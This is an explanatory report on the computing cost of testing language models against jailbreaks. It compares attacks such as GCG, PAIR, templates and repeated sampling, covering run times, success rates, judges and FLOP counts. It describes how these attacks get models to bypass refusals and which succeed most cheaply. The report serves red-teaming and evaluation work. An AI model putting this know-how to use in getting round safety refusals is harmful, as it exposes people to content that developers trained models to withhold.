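# The cost of testing language models against jailbreaks: attack run times and cheaper proxy tests

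## What a jailbreak test does and how its cost is counted

A large language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Developers train the chat versions of these models to refuse some requests, such as help with malware or fraud, and a jailbreak is an input that gets the model to comply anyway. Companies, universities and government institutes search for jailbreaks so that developers can fix the weaknesses they reveal. Much of this search is automated. A program called an attack tries to produce a jailbreak, and the tester reports how often it succeeded.

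The computing time for such a search varies widely. Sending the harmful request unmodified requires only one reply, which usually takes a few seconds. GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient) is the standard attack on models whose internals the tester can see. In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) ran it on models with 7 billion parameters, which are small by current standards, and it took 20 minutes per test case on one data-centre graphics processor (GPU). A tester with a fixed amount of computing time can run strong attacks on a few requests or weak ones on many. The choice matters less if the weak attacks predict the results of the strong ones well.

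### From a request to a success rate

HarmBench is a public set of 510 harmful requests, with code for running attacks and a model for scoring the replies. The original study compared 18 attacks on 33 models. Later researchers have reused its requests, attack code and scoring model, often in studies that have little else in common.

A HarmBench test has three stages, as do most other jailbreak tests. First, the attack turns a harmful request, such as one for a phishing email, into a test case, the text sent to the model under test (the target). The target then writes a reply. HarmBench fixes the length of that reply because, under the cruder scoring of earlier studies, length alone could change the results by up to 30%. Finally, a judge, which is a model or classifier, decides whether the reply counts as harmful. HarmBench's judge counts any clear attempt at the task, including code with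 errors, because otherwise a model too weak to write working malware would look safe.

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of requests on which the attack obtains a reply that the judge calls harmful. An attack that succeeds on 60 of 200 requests has an ASR of 30%. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the name is a little misleading, because ASR counts the requests on which the attack succeeds, not the individual attempts that work. A tester who tries each request 50 times and counts any success will report a higher ASR than one who tries each request once, even with the same model and prompts.

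The judge matters more than its place at the end of the line suggests. HarmBench's judge agreed with human labels 93.2% of the time on its developers' own validation set. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, gave eight judges the same 1,040 replies, which GCG had drawn from two older Llama models. The resulting ASRs ran from 1.9% to 7.7%, depending on the judge and the model, where a human annotator found 4.2% for one model and 5.0% for the other. HarmBench's judge missed 21 of the 48 replies that the annotator had marked as successes and added 6 of its own. It still agreed with the annotator on 97% of all the replies, because almost all of them were harmless. High agreement says little about a judge when successes are rare. (There was only one annotator, so the human labels are a reference point and not the truth.)

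### What one step of an attack computes

GCG is a gradient-based attack that adds tokens to the request and improves them step by step. Each step starts with a forward and a backward pass through the target to get gradients, which estimate how each possible token change would affect the probability of a compliant reply. GCG then tries a batch of promising changes, with one forward pass for each, and keeps the best. This requires white-box access, meaning access to the model's weights. In *Position*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026) count 256,000 forward passes and 500 backward passes for a single request with default settings.

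An attacker-model method needs only black-box access, meaning it can send prompts to the target and read the replies. The standard example is PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), introduced in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023). A second language model writes a candidate prompt, the target replies, and a judge scores the reply. If the attempt fails, the second model receives the prompt, reply and score and writes a new candidate. Each step therefore requires the two models to write one text each and the judge to read one reply.

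Template attacks skip the search and place the request in ready-made text. Each step requires one reply from the target and one judgement, about the same computation as sending the request without a template. Computing costs do not include the labour of inventing the template.

Repeated sampling is simpler still. Chat models normally pick their tokens with some randomness, so the same prompt yields different replies, and each step of this attack generates one more. If each reply has probability *p* of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful reply in *K* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. Chouldechova and colleagues work through the case of *p* = 1% and *K* = 392, where the chance is 98%. Generating an extra reply also takes far less computation than a gradient search. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Beyer, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) reports that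 the single reply GCG generates at the end of its run accounts for less than 0.01% of its computation.

None of these methods is enough on its own for a thorough test. In the HarmBench comparison, every attack did badly against at least one model, and every model was vulnerable to at least one attack. Testers therefore run an attack suite, which is several attacks on the same requests, and count a request as broken if any attack succeeds. The suite's cost is the sum of the costs of its attacks, so the slowest attack tends to account for most of it.

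### Units of cost

Papers on jailbreaks report cost in at least six units.

| Unit | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds (wall-clock time) | Elapsed time on stated hardware | How many processors ran at once |
| GPU-hours | Hours multiplied by the number of GPUs | Differences in speed between GPUs |
| Queries | Calls to the target model | The work in each call; the attacker model and the judge |
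| Tokens | Text that the models read and write | The size of the models |
| FLOPs | Floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic of the computation | How fast the hardware performs them |
| Dollars | The bill for hardware or for access to a hosted model | The computation behind the price |

The choice of unit can change a comparison by orders of magnitude. Chao and colleagues compared PAIR with GCG on Vicuna, an open chat model from 2023. PAIR needed 10 queries per success on average, against a budget of about 256,000 for GCG, a ratio of more than 25,000. PAIR took 34 seconds and GCG took 1.8 hours, a ratio of only about 190. Much of the discrepancy arises because "query" means something different for each attack. A GCG query is one forward pass over a short text, and a GPU can process many of those in parallel, whereas a PAIR query is a whole reply that the target has to write token by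 token. PAIR's 34 seconds also came from using hosted models, at a price of 2.6 cents, and the comparison leaves out the time used on the host's GPUs.

Equal query counts can mislead in the opposite direction. For example, two hypothetical attacks might each break a model on the tenth query. In this example, one unit of work is passing one token through the target, and the judge's work is not counted.

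- The template attack sends a 100-token prompt and gets a 200-token reply each time. That is 300 units per query and 3,000 in all.
- The gradient-based attack spends the same 300 units on each reply. Before asking for it, though, the attack computes gradients (about 300 units, since a backward pass costs roughly twice a forward one) and tries 100 candidate prompts of 100 tokens each (10,000 units). That is 10,600 units per query and 106,000 in all.

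A table of results would list both as "success in 10 queries", although one took 35 times as much computation as the other. Real runs show a similar but less exact gap. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, allowed each attack ten steps on each of 200 requests. The template attack and PAIR took about 0.5 to 1 GPU-hour per run, and GCG took 3 to 10. They propose counting FLOPs, which do not depend on the hardware.

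### The evaluator's cost and the attacker's cost

Evaluators use these figures to estimate how much effort it takes to test a model, and people assessing risk use the same figures to estimate how much it takes to break one. Ehghaghi and colleagues compare the effort of breaking a model to the "work factor" of classical computer security, which is the effort an adversary must spend to breach a system. A low figure is good for the evaluator but bad for the developer, because it means the model is easy to break.

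An attacker and an evaluator also have different work to do. An attacker may want only one harmful answer, can stop after getting it, and can judge it by reading it. An evaluator has to run every request on every model, and failed attempts use compute too. *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (2026) used 11,279 requests. For one jailbreak on one model, generating the replies took 60 to 80 hours on a GPU, and judging them took another 30. That is about 35 seconds per request, but over 980 pairings of jailbreak and model it comes to roughly 107,000 GPU-hours.

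Published figures often mix up the queries needed for a successful attack with those needed for the whole test. "Queries per success" averages over successful attacks only, so it leaves out the queries used on failures. Against Llama 2, PAIR succeeded on 4 of 100 requests, with an average of 56 queries per success. Each of the 96 failures used the full budget of 90 queries, so the whole test took nearly 8,900 queries, or about 2,200 for each success. An attacker who cannot tell in advance which requests will work should expect to need about as many.

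The FLOP counts in *Risk Under Pressure* have the reverse problem. Ehghaghi and colleagues present them as a measure of adversarial effort, but they include the judge's computation at every step. The paper reports that the judge reads about 2,000 tokens per step on average, while the target writes between 180 and 320. When the two models are of similar size, most of the computation counted for a template attack therefore comes from the judge, and none of that would be needed if a person read the replies instead.

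### Why an attack result is a lower bound

A successful attack proves that the model can give a harmful reply to that request, while a failed one shows only that this search, with this budget, did not find an input that works. Nobody can check every input, because there are far more possible strings of 20 tokens than particles in the known universe, as Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) note in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. An evaluation therefore gives only a lower bound on the model's worst behaviour. The same problem came up earlier in research on image classifiers, where stronger attacks also give tighter bounds but usually take more computation. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) aims to ease this trade-off.

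The bound can be very loose. An earlier study measured an ASR of 31% for unmodified requests to Llama 2 7B Chat, with one reply per request. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 requests, drew 50 replies to each, and got 83%. The two studies used different judges, and many of the requests were not really harmful, so neither figure is very reliable. But the judges probably agreed on most replies, and the gap is far too wide for the difference in judges alone to explain.

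The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states that a red team's failure to find risks does not imply that the risks are low. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives a numerical example. If a model produces harmful output on either 1 prompt in 1,000 or 1 in 2,000, and a test of 520 prompts finds none, the odds in favour of the higher rate fall only to 0.77 times what they were before the test.

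The bound holds for real successes, but judges make mistakes. If a judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless replies, independently each time, then 50 harmless replies to one request have a 64% chance of producing at least one false success. The measured ASR can therefore be higher than the true one, and this is more likely with repeated sampling than with a method that submits a single reply.

### Comparing two orderings of models

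A cheaper test usually gives a looser bound, but that need not matter to someone who only wants to know which of several models is weakest. A test that understates every model's vulnerability can still put the models in the right order. This is the hope behind proxy tests, cheap measurements that stand in for a costly attack suite, and researchers check it with correlation coefficients. Here are invented results for five models:

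| Model | Cheap test, ASR | Attack suite, ASR |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 20% |
| B | 6% | 30% |
| C | 4% | 40% |
| D | 10% | 50% |
| E | 12% | 95% |

The proxy test is a very poor estimate of the suite's result, but its ranking is nearly right, with only B and C swapped. Three coefficients measure how well the proxy and the suite agree, each on a scale from −1 (complete disagreement) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (complete agreement).

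Pearson's coefficient measures how closely the pairs of numbers follow a straight line, and is 0.88 here. Spearman's r_s applies the same calculation to the ranks, first to fifth, ignoring the distances between models, and is 0.90. Kendall's tau is based on whether the two tests put each pair of models in the same order. Five models make ten pairs, and both tests order nine of them the same way, so tau is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.80. Tau is often lower than r_s on the same data, so a tau from one paper and an r_s from another are not directly comparable.

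Pearson's coefficient is sensitive to extreme values. If the proxy test had given model E 60% instead of 12%, Pearson would rise to 0.95, although B and C would still be in the wrong order and the two rank correlations would not change. All three coefficients are less reliable when few models are compared. Five models can be ranked in 120 ways, and 5 of those give a tau of 0.80 or better, so a test that ranked the models at random would score that well about once in 24 attempts.

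## Run times reported in attack papers and what they add up to

Papers that introduce a jailbreak attack often report its run time alongside its success rate, usually with the times of a few older attacks for comparison. These figures are the main public evidence on how long attacks take, but they are hard to combine because two papers can report times for the same attack that differ by a factor of ten.

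### Published timings

In *Attention-Guided Reward for Reinforcement Learning-based Jailbreak against Large Reasoning Models*, Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026) compared seven attacks on Qwen3-8B, an open 8-billion-parameter model that writes out its reasoning before answering. They ran their experiments on one A100, an Nvidia data-centre GPU from 2020, and stopped each attack at its first success. Their own method, AGR, trains a small network to choose how a helper model should reword the request next. AutoDAN evolves prompts by a genetic search, and ReNeLLM, H-CoT and AutoRAN rewrite the request in several rounds, as PAIR does.

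| Attack | Seconds per successful attack | ASR | Seconds divided by ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 6,480 | 21.3% | 30,400 |
| AutoDAN | 838 | 43.3% | 1,940 |
| ReNeLLM | 132 | 56.7% | 233 |
| PAIR | 34 | 32.0% | 106 |
| H-CoT | 30.5 | 90.7% | 34 |
| AutoRAN | 24.8 | 90.0% | 28 |
| AGR | 10.8 | 96.0% | 11 |

(The last column is a rough correction for failed attempts, explained below.)

The GCG and PAIR rows look doubtful. Lin and colleagues write that they measured all the times on the same model and hardware, but their times for GCG (6,480 seconds, or 1.8 hours) and PAIR (34 seconds) exactly match those that Chao and colleagues published for Vicuna in 2023. This is unlikely to be a coincidence. If the two figures were carried over, they don't show how long the attacks take on Qwen3-8B.

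Other recent papers report much shorter GCG runs. *One Leak Away* (Tan, Wen and colleagues, 2025) reports about 10 minutes per request for GCG, run for 500 steps, and about 3 minutes for its own method. In *Sockpuppetting*, Dotsinski and Eustratiadis (2026) ran GCG on 100 requests for each of three models, with a limit of 500 steps and rules for stopping sooner. The searches took 18 A100-hours for Gemma-7B, 22 for Qwen3-8B and 24 for Llama-3.1-8B, or 650 to 860 seconds per request. The Qwen3-8B time, about 790 seconds per request, is an eighth of the figure in the table above for the same model and type of GPU.

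The figures for AutoDAN are closer together. *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable* (2026) reports that an experiment with 100 pairs of prompts took 18 to 50 hours on one A100, depending on the target model. That is about 650 to 1,800 seconds per pair, but it includes the whole experiment, not only the attack. Model size explains only part of the range, since Gemma-3-4B took 30 hours and Llama-3.1-8B, with about twice as many parameters, took 22.

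When an attack relies on a helper model, calls to the target may take up little of the run time. One attack in *Reasoning-targeted Jailbreak Attacks on Large Reasoning Models via Semantic Triggers* (2026) takes about 190 seconds. It makes three calls to a helper model on a local GPU, which take about 50 seconds each. It also makes two calls to the target and one for judging, all to hosted models, which take about 10 seconds each. A faster GPU for the helper could cut the total by more than half without making the target any easier to break.

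### Time per request and time per success

Some papers report an attack's run time per request, and others report its run time per success. For an attack that often fails, the second figure is much larger. Suppose an attack takes 600 seconds on every request and succeeds on 30% of them. On 100 requests it runs for 60,000 seconds and succeeds 30 times, so the time per success is 2,000 seconds.

Early stopping adds a third possibility. Suppose the attack now stops as soon as it succeeds, after 200 seconds on average, while failures still run for the full 600. The 100 requests take 30 × 200 + 70 × 600 = 48,000 seconds. From this one run, a paper could report any of three times:

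- 200 seconds, the average over successful attacks;
- 480 seconds, the average over all requests;
- 1,600 seconds, the total time divided by the number of successes.

AGR's 10.8 seconds is an average over successful requests only. Lin and colleagues report 6.3 seconds per round and an average of 1.71 rounds per success, which multiply to 10.8. Leaving out failed requests, which use all five permitted rounds, makes little difference for AGR because it fails on only 4% of requests, but GCG fails almost four times for every success. Dividing each time by the ASR, as in the last column of the table, raises GCG's time from 600 times AGR's to about 2,700 times. This probably still understates the time per success, because it assumes that a failure takes only as long as a success.

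The success rate in this calculation is uncertain. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis collected published success rates for GCG on Llama 2 7B with the AdvBench requests. The original GCG paper reported 88%, and later papers reported 68%, 43%, 33% and 23.7%. At 600 seconds per request, the average time per success is about 680 seconds at the highest of these rates and about 2,500 at the lowest. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis think randomness in the search probably explains the spread. In their own runs, GCG did little better than the unmodified requests on two of the three models, though they note that their rules for stopping early may have weakened it slightly.

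### Steps, stopping rules and hardware

The length of a GCG run depends on how many steps the tester allows and how long each step takes, and papers differ on both. *Iterative Self-Tuning LLMs for Enhanced Jailbreaking Capabilities* (2024) reports about 2 hours per request for 1,000 steps on an A100, or about 7.2 seconds per step. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) reports about 1.3 seconds per step against Llama 3 on an H100, the A100's successor. At that speed, 500 steps take about 11 minutes.

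The first run is about 11 times as long as the second. It took twice as many steps, which accounts for a factor of 2. The difference in GPUs accounts for another factor of 1.5 to 1.8, if the conversion factors that Dotsinski and Eustratiadis measured for their three models also hold here. That leaves a factor of 3 to 4 for differences in software, target model and text length.

Software can plausibly account for much of this difference. A program's speed depends partly on how many candidate changes it tests at once, which is limited by the GPU's memory. The program can also process the beginning of the text once and reuse the result, since that part is the same for every candidate. The 1.3-second figure comes from HarmBench's code with this kind of caching. HarmBench's own 2024 figure of 20 minutes per test case lies between the figures for the two runs.

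Stopping rules vary as well. A program can stop when a judge calls a reply harmful, but this requires generating and judging replies during the search. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis used a rule that needs less computation. GCG tries to make a particular compliant opening more likely, and their program stopped once the model would write that opening by default. It also gave up if the best candidate had not changed for a set number of steps. Stopping at the opening can end a search that has not produced a harmful reply, since a model may open with agreement and then give nothing useful. Giving up early saves time on requests that look hopeless but risks abandoning some that would have worked later.

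Converting hours between GPU types is another source of error. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis ran some jobs on H100s, including all of the GCG runs on Gemma, and converted the hours to A100-hours by comparing how long the same step took on each GPU. The 18 A100-hours for Gemma therefore represent about 12 hours of actual running time on H100s. The conversion factor also varied by model, from 1.5 for Gemma to 1.8 for Llama, so applying one factor to every model would give errors of up to a fifth.

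### Preparation that the tables leave out

Several attacks are fast because of work done beforehand. Training AGR's network takes about 15 hours (54,000 seconds) on an A100, which the 10.8-second figure excludes. AutoRAN, the next fastest attack in the table, takes about 16 seconds longer per success when failed attempts are included, so AGR would have to succeed more than 3,000 times to make up the training time.

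The 3 minutes per request that Tan and colleagues report for their method also exclude preparation. The method attacks fine-tuned versions of a public model without access to them, so it first has to learn which prompts carry over from one version to another. To prepare, they fine-tuned four stand-in models, which took about 45 minutes each on eight H100s, or 24 GPU-hours in total. They also ran GCG on 400 requests, which at 10 minutes per request adds 67 GPU-hours. Each later request takes 7 minutes less than with GCG, so it takes nearly 800 requests to make up the preparation time. The method is mainly meant for models that GCG cannot attack directly, but a table showing 3 minutes against 10 is misleading about how much GPU time a test of 100 requests would take.

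Whether preparation time should count depends on how often the tester will reuse the result. A laboratory that tests every new version of a model might spread that time over many thousands of requests, provided the trained attacker still works on the new versions. *JailbreakRadar* (2024), a benchmark of jailbreak attacks, reports that AdvPrompter's attacker model is slow to fine-tune but then generates the prompts in only about 40 minutes. The benchmark records zero time for most human-written and obfuscation attacks, since changing the text takes almost none. This is reasonable for the search, but generating the target model's reply and judging it take nearly all the time in such attacks.

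### Who does the timing

In most of these papers, the people who invented an attack also ran the competing attacks. They have good reason to make their own code fast and less reason to optimise anyone else's. The 2-hour GCG figure is an example. *Iterative Self-Tuning LLMs* introduces ADV-LLM, an attacker model that took 288 A100-hours to train, and compares it with AmpleGCG, an earlier attacker model trained on prompts that GCG had found. The AmpleGCG paper gave no cost for collecting those prompts, so the ADV-LLM paper estimated it: 318 requests at 2 hours each, or 636 A100-hours. At 1.3 seconds per step, the same 318 runs would take about 115 H100-hours, equivalent to roughly 170 to 210 A100-hours. ADV-LLM would then cost more than the data collection and not less than half as much. (AmpleGCG also needs fine-tuning afterwards, so the full comparison could still go either way.)

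*REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* reports that its variant of GCG takes 2.6 to 13.2 seconds per step, depending on the length and harmfulness of the replies, which is 2 to 11 times as long as the original takes. Timings like these are more believable because they count against the paper's own method.

Comparisons by people who didn't invent the attacks are rarer. *Comparative Analysis of Automated Red Teaming in LLMs*, by Martignago, Pagliuso Neto and Miers, presented at the Brazilian cybersecurity symposium SBSeg 2026, compares three attacks. AttnGCG is a version of GCG that also steers which parts of the input the model attends to. GPTFuzzer starts from 25 human-written templates and uses a second model to produce variations on them. PAPILLON also uses a second model, but it starts with no templates and tailors each one to a single request. Each attack ran against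 Llama 3.1 8B on one RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell GPU, using 18 requests from HarmBench and up to 500 iterations per request. PAPILLON stopped working on a request once it succeeded, while the other two ran all 500 iterations.

| Attack | Total time | Successes out of 18 | Time per request | Time per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnGCG | 6 h 26 min | 1 | 21 min | 6 h 26 min |
| GPTFuzzer | 3 h 9 min | 15 | 10 min | 13 min |
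| PAPILLON | 5 h 47 min | 4 | 19 min | 87 min |

AttnGCG took about twice as long per request as GPTFuzzer and about 30 times as long per success. The PAPILLON paper had reported a higher success rate and fewer queries than GPTFuzzer, but in this test PAPILLON had a much lower success rate and took longer. Martignago and colleagues suggest that GPTFuzzer had an advantage because the older templates already worked on this model. GPTFuzzer also tries each new template on all 18 requests, which spreads the work of writing it across them. Using the second model cost $0.47 for GPTFuzzer and $2.70 for PAPILLON, not counting the local GPU.

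GPTFuzzer's lead is too large to put down to chance, even with only 18 requests. The order of the other two is much less certain, since 4 successes against 1 could easily be luck. The 500-iteration budget is also unequal, since each iteration is a full gradient step for AttnGCG but a single reply per request for GPTFuzzer. The scoring favoured GPTFuzzer because a request counted as broken if any of up to 500 replies passed both GPTFuzzer's own judge and the common one, whereas AttnGCG submitted one reply per request. Nobody checked the common judge against human labels, so some of the 15 successes may be false.

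### From one request to a testing programme

A developer does not test a model only once. Training produces a series of checkpoints, which are saved versions of the model, and a change to any of them can weaken its refusals. The time for a full programme is a product:

total time = models × checkpoints per model × requests × attacks × time per request

If the attacks differ in speed, the sum of their times replaces the last two factors. For one model with 10 checkpoints, 300 requests and one attack that takes 600 seconds, the total is 1.8 million seconds, or 500 GPU-hours. Eight GPUs would need about two and a half days. Sending the same requests unmodified, at 3 seconds each, would take two and a half hours on one GPU. One published suite of six attacks takes 1,731 seconds per request, so running it instead of the single attack would take about 1,440 GPU-hours.

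A careful tester would need more than this, because GCG's results vary from run to run and comparing two checkpoints may require several runs of each. Most of the timings above also come from models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. Computation per token grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, so attacking a conventional 70-billion-parameter model would take about nine times as much computation as attacking an 8-billion-parameter one.

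Dotsinski and Eustratiadis ran GCG on only the first 100 of AdvBench's 520 requests because it takes so much compute. Those runs took 64 A100-hours for the three models, and the full set would have taken about 330. They ran their prefilling attacks, which fix the first words of the model's reply and need no search, on all 520 requests. Their main experiments took about 450 A100-hours in total, not counting development or failed and discarded runs.

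*Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* gives the largest total in these papers, a rough estimate of 107,000 GPU-hours to reproduce its results with 70 jailbreaks on 14 models. Judging accounts for about 29,400 of those hours, a little over a quarter. The judge has 27 billion parameters, far more than the smaller targets, which start at 270 million; the largest target has 120 billion. The estimate uses the longest time for generating the replies, and the shortest would reduce the total to about 88,000 GPU-hours. The full 107,000 would take about six weeks on 100 GPUs.

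The 70 jailbreaks are fixed ways of rewriting a request, so none of that time went on gradient searches. At 600 seconds per request, GCG would take about 26,000 GPU-hours on the same requests and models, compared with about 1,540 for one of the fixed jailbreaks. All 70 together used about four times as much GPU time as GCG would have, so the number of attacks can matter as much as the GPU time each one takes.

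The study's proposed attack is partly meant to avoid this multiplication. It uses a bandit algorithm, which tries only a small, constant number of jailbreaks on each request and learns by trial and error to favour those that work most often. With one jailbreak per request, a pass over the whole set would take about 110 GPU-hours per model, compared with 7,700 for trying all 70. This suits an attacker who wants the best jailbreak for a particular model, but it is less useful to an evaluator who needs an accurate success rate for every jailbreak, because the algorithm soon stops trying the weak ones.

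*JALMBench* (2025), a benchmark of jailbreaks against models that accept audio, took about 6,000 GPU-hours, or roughly a month of continuous running on eight Nvidia L20 GPUs.

Testers can also control the total by fixing the time per request in advance. Sadasivan and colleagues introduced BEAST in *Fast Adversarial Attacks on Language Models In One GPU Minute* (2024). At one minute per request, the programme of 10 checkpoints and 300 requests would take 50 GPU-hours instead of 500. But the faster attack may be weaker. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis write that BEAST and other later methods meant to reduce GCG's computation have lower success rates under the conditions of the original GCG study. A fixed limit makes the total time predictable, but results from one minute of searching may not show how a model would hold up against ten.

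### What a run-time table needs to state

Few papers give enough detail for others to reuse their run times. Of six earlier comparisons that Martignago and colleagues reviewed, one reported costs in full and one in part. In *A Single Suffix to Break Them All*, Zhe, Tan and colleagues (2026) name the target model and the number of requests and say that they used the same hardware for every attack. But their cost analysis does not name the GPU or include preparation, and it shows the times only in a bar chart. The appendix by Dotsinski and Eustratiadis is much better because it gives the search time for each attack and model, the conversion factors, the time for replies and judging, and a list of excluded runs.

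A table that others can use needs at least the following:

- the target model, the set of requests and how many of them the attack ran on;
- the type and number of GPUs, with any conversion between types, and which models ran on someone else's hardware;
- the maximum number of steps or queries, and the exact rule for stopping before it;
- the average time over all requests, including failures, together with the ASR and the judge behind it;
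- separate times for the search, the target's replies and the judging;
- the cost of preparation, and whether the tester must repeat it for each new target;
- the software used for each attack, and whether its authors or a competitor ran it.

A reader can calculate the time per success from the average time over all requests and the ASR, but not from an average over successes alone. If papers counted floating-point operations, readers would not need to convert between GPUs, but they would still need the rest of the list.

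## Counting operations instead of seconds

Testers usually estimate the number of floating-point operations (FLOPs) in an attack from the sizes of the models and the amount of text the models process. One TFLOP is 10^12 floating-point operations.

### The cost of one pass

For each token that a model reads or writes, it uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition. A forward pass therefore takes about

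FLOPs = 2 × parameters × tokens

For a model with 8 billion parameters, the rule gives 16 billion operations per token, or 1.6 TFLOPs for a text of 100 tokens. It leaves out some of the computation that relates tokens to one another, but this omitted part is small for short texts. If a model uses only some of its parameters on each token, only those parameters count.

A backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, because at each layer it calculates both how the result depends on the layer's input and how it depends on the layer's weights. Each calculation takes about as much work as the forward pass. The research group Epoch AI found that the ratio is almost always close to 2:1 in deep networks trained on large batches, though it can range from 1:1 to 3:1. GCG never changes the weights, so an efficient program can skip the calculation for them. This saves little,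 because GCG runs only one backward pass for every hundred or more forward passes.

### From one pass to one attack step

In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi and colleagues count the work of every model involved in an attack. With "size" standing for a model's number of parameters, the cost of a step is as follows:

- A template step costs 2 × target size × reply tokens, for writing the reply, plus 2 × judge size × judge tokens, for judging it.
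- A PAIR step costs the same, plus 2 × attacker size × attacker tokens, for reading the last attempt and writing a new prompt.
- A GCG step costs the same as a template step, plus 2 × target size × optimisation tokens × (3 + candidates). The optimisation tokens are the text that GCG runs through the target during its search. The 3 stands for the forward and backward pass that produce the gradients, and each candidate change needs one more forward pass.

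Suppose that the target and the judge each have 8 billion parameters, the target writes 250 tokens and the judge processes 2,000. GCG tests 128 candidates on a text of 100 tokens. PAIR's attacker model has 7 billion parameters, as in the paper, and processes 600 tokens, which is a guess. In TFLOPs, one step then costs:

| | Template | PAIR | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for token changes | 0 | 0 | 209.6 |
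| Attacker model | 0 | 8.4 | 0 |
| Target's reply | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Judge | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| Total | 36 | 44.4 | 245.6 |
| Judge's share | 89% | 72% | 13% |

Judging uses most of the compute in the template step, as it does in direct prompting. Halving the length of the reply would save 2 TFLOPs out of 36, while halving the text that the judge processes would save 16. A tester who wants to reduce compute further should therefore start with the judge, for example by using a smaller one or giving it shorter instructions. Either change could make the judge less accurate, and the test may not be worth running if the judge is poor.

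Including the judge also narrows the gap between attacks. The GCG step takes 53 times as many operations as the template step without the judge, but only about 7 times as many with it.

Counting the judge's computation also shrinks the differences between targets. A target with 7 billion parameters needs 14 times as much computation for its reply as one with 0.5 billion, but with an 8-billion-parameter judge, the whole template step takes only 10% more computation for the larger target. This may partly explain why Ehghaghi and colleagues found that breaking the larger of two models of these sizes with templates took only 2.8 times as much computation.

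### A mismatch with the published totals

These sums do not match the totals in *Risk Under Pressure*. The paper reports that reaching a 50% success rate on Tulu3-Base, an 8-billion-parameter model not yet trained to refuse requests, takes an average of 9.2 TFLOPs with templates and 59.3 with GCG. But an attack has to complete at least one step, and a single step should take about 36 TFLOPs with templates or 246 with GCG. The paper's totals for a second set of requests are nearly the same, at 9.0 and 60.0, so a misprint is unlikely.

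The estimate of 2,000 tokens for the judge appears too high. According to one of the paper's appendices, the program cuts the request to 1,000 characters and the reply to 1,500 before judging. With the instructions, that comes to roughly 1,000 tokens of ordinary English. The template step would then take 20 TFLOPs, still about twice its published total, and the GCG step would take 230, nearly four times its published total.

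The way the 50% point is calculated might explain another part of the gap. If the first step succeeds on almost every request, a straight line drawn from zero to that step reaches 50% at about half the step's compute. That could explain a factor of up to two, which would be enough for templates but not for GCG. The appendices on the attack procedure and the judge do not explain the rest.

The ratio between the two attacks is more consistent. GCG uses 6.4 times as many FLOPs as templates in the published totals and 6.8 times as many in the example. The paper's comparisons between attacks may therefore be sound even if its absolute figures are too low, but combining those figures with FLOP counts from elsewhere would be unwise.

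Beyer and colleagues provide a separate check in their study of repeated sampling. For Llama 3.1 8B, they put a 256-token reply at 3.8 TFLOPs, close to the 4.1 that the rule gives. Their GCG step uses 330 TFLOPs and their PAIR step 97, both more than in the example. GCG's default of 512 candidates per step is four times the number in the example, so a higher figure is expected. The compute for a PAIR step depends heavily on the attacker model and how much of the conversation it reprocesses.

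The operation count also includes the tokens in the prompt, which the example leaves out. Processing the prompt takes between 2.4 and 12 TFLOPs, so a long prompt can require more computation than the reply.

### Why count operations

The main advantage of counting FLOPs is that a slow GPU or badly written code does not make an attack seem to need more computation. Beyer and colleagues choose FLOPs partly because some attack programs have been optimized for speed much more than others. They also expect FLOPs to track the price of running hosted models reasonably well.

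With an operation count, a reader can also change one part of the sum without running the attack again, which isn't possible with a single run time. If the target in the example had 70 billion parameters, the reply would take 35 TFLOPs instead of 4. The template step would rise from 36 to 67 TFLOPs, a little less than double, and the GCG step from 246 to about 1,900, nearly eight times as much.

FLOP counts still depend on the software, so two papers can apply the same formula to the same attack and get quite different answers. GCG's candidates share some of their text, and a program that caches its results for that text performs fewer operations. At 512 candidates, the 330 TFLOPs that Beyer and colleagues report correspond to only about 40 tokens per candidate. Processing 100 tokens for each would take over 800 TFLOPs. Beyer and colleagues allow for this kind of caching, whereas Boreiko,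 Panfilov and colleagues (2025), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, give some of their counts without it.

Caching can even change which attack looks best. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) studies an attack that makes many random variations of a prompt and can draw several replies to each. If every reply takes the same amount of compute, it is best to draw one reply per variation. With caching, however, the language model can reuse stored results for a second reply to the same prompt, while it has to read a new variation from the start. In the paper's fitted model, the best number is 2.6 replies per variation when reading the prompt takes 0.4 times as much compute as writing a reply, and 9.1 when it takes four times as much.

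Reading a 100-token prompt takes 0.4 times as much compute as generating a 250-token reply, leaving out judging. If judging each reply takes another 32 TFLOPs, the ratio drops to about 0.04, and the best number of replies per prompt falls to almost one.

### Why operations do not convert neatly into hours

A GPU rarely runs at its maximum speed. Epoch AI measured utilisation, the fraction of that maximum a program achieves, and found it was between 30% and 75% for most of the networks it tested. *Estimating training compute of Deep Learning models*, by Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, recommends assuming 30% when estimating training compute for large language models. Utilisation can be well below 30% during attacks because much of the run time goes to generating text.

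To write one token, the GPU has to fetch all the model's weights from memory. At 16 bits per parameter, an 8-billion-parameter model takes up 16 gigabytes. An A100 can fetch about 2,000 gigabytes per second, so each token takes at least 8 milliseconds and a 250-token reply takes 2 seconds. That reply requires only 4 TFLOPs of arithmetic, and the A100 can do up to 312 TFLOPs per second, so the GPU spends more than 99% of the time waiting for data.

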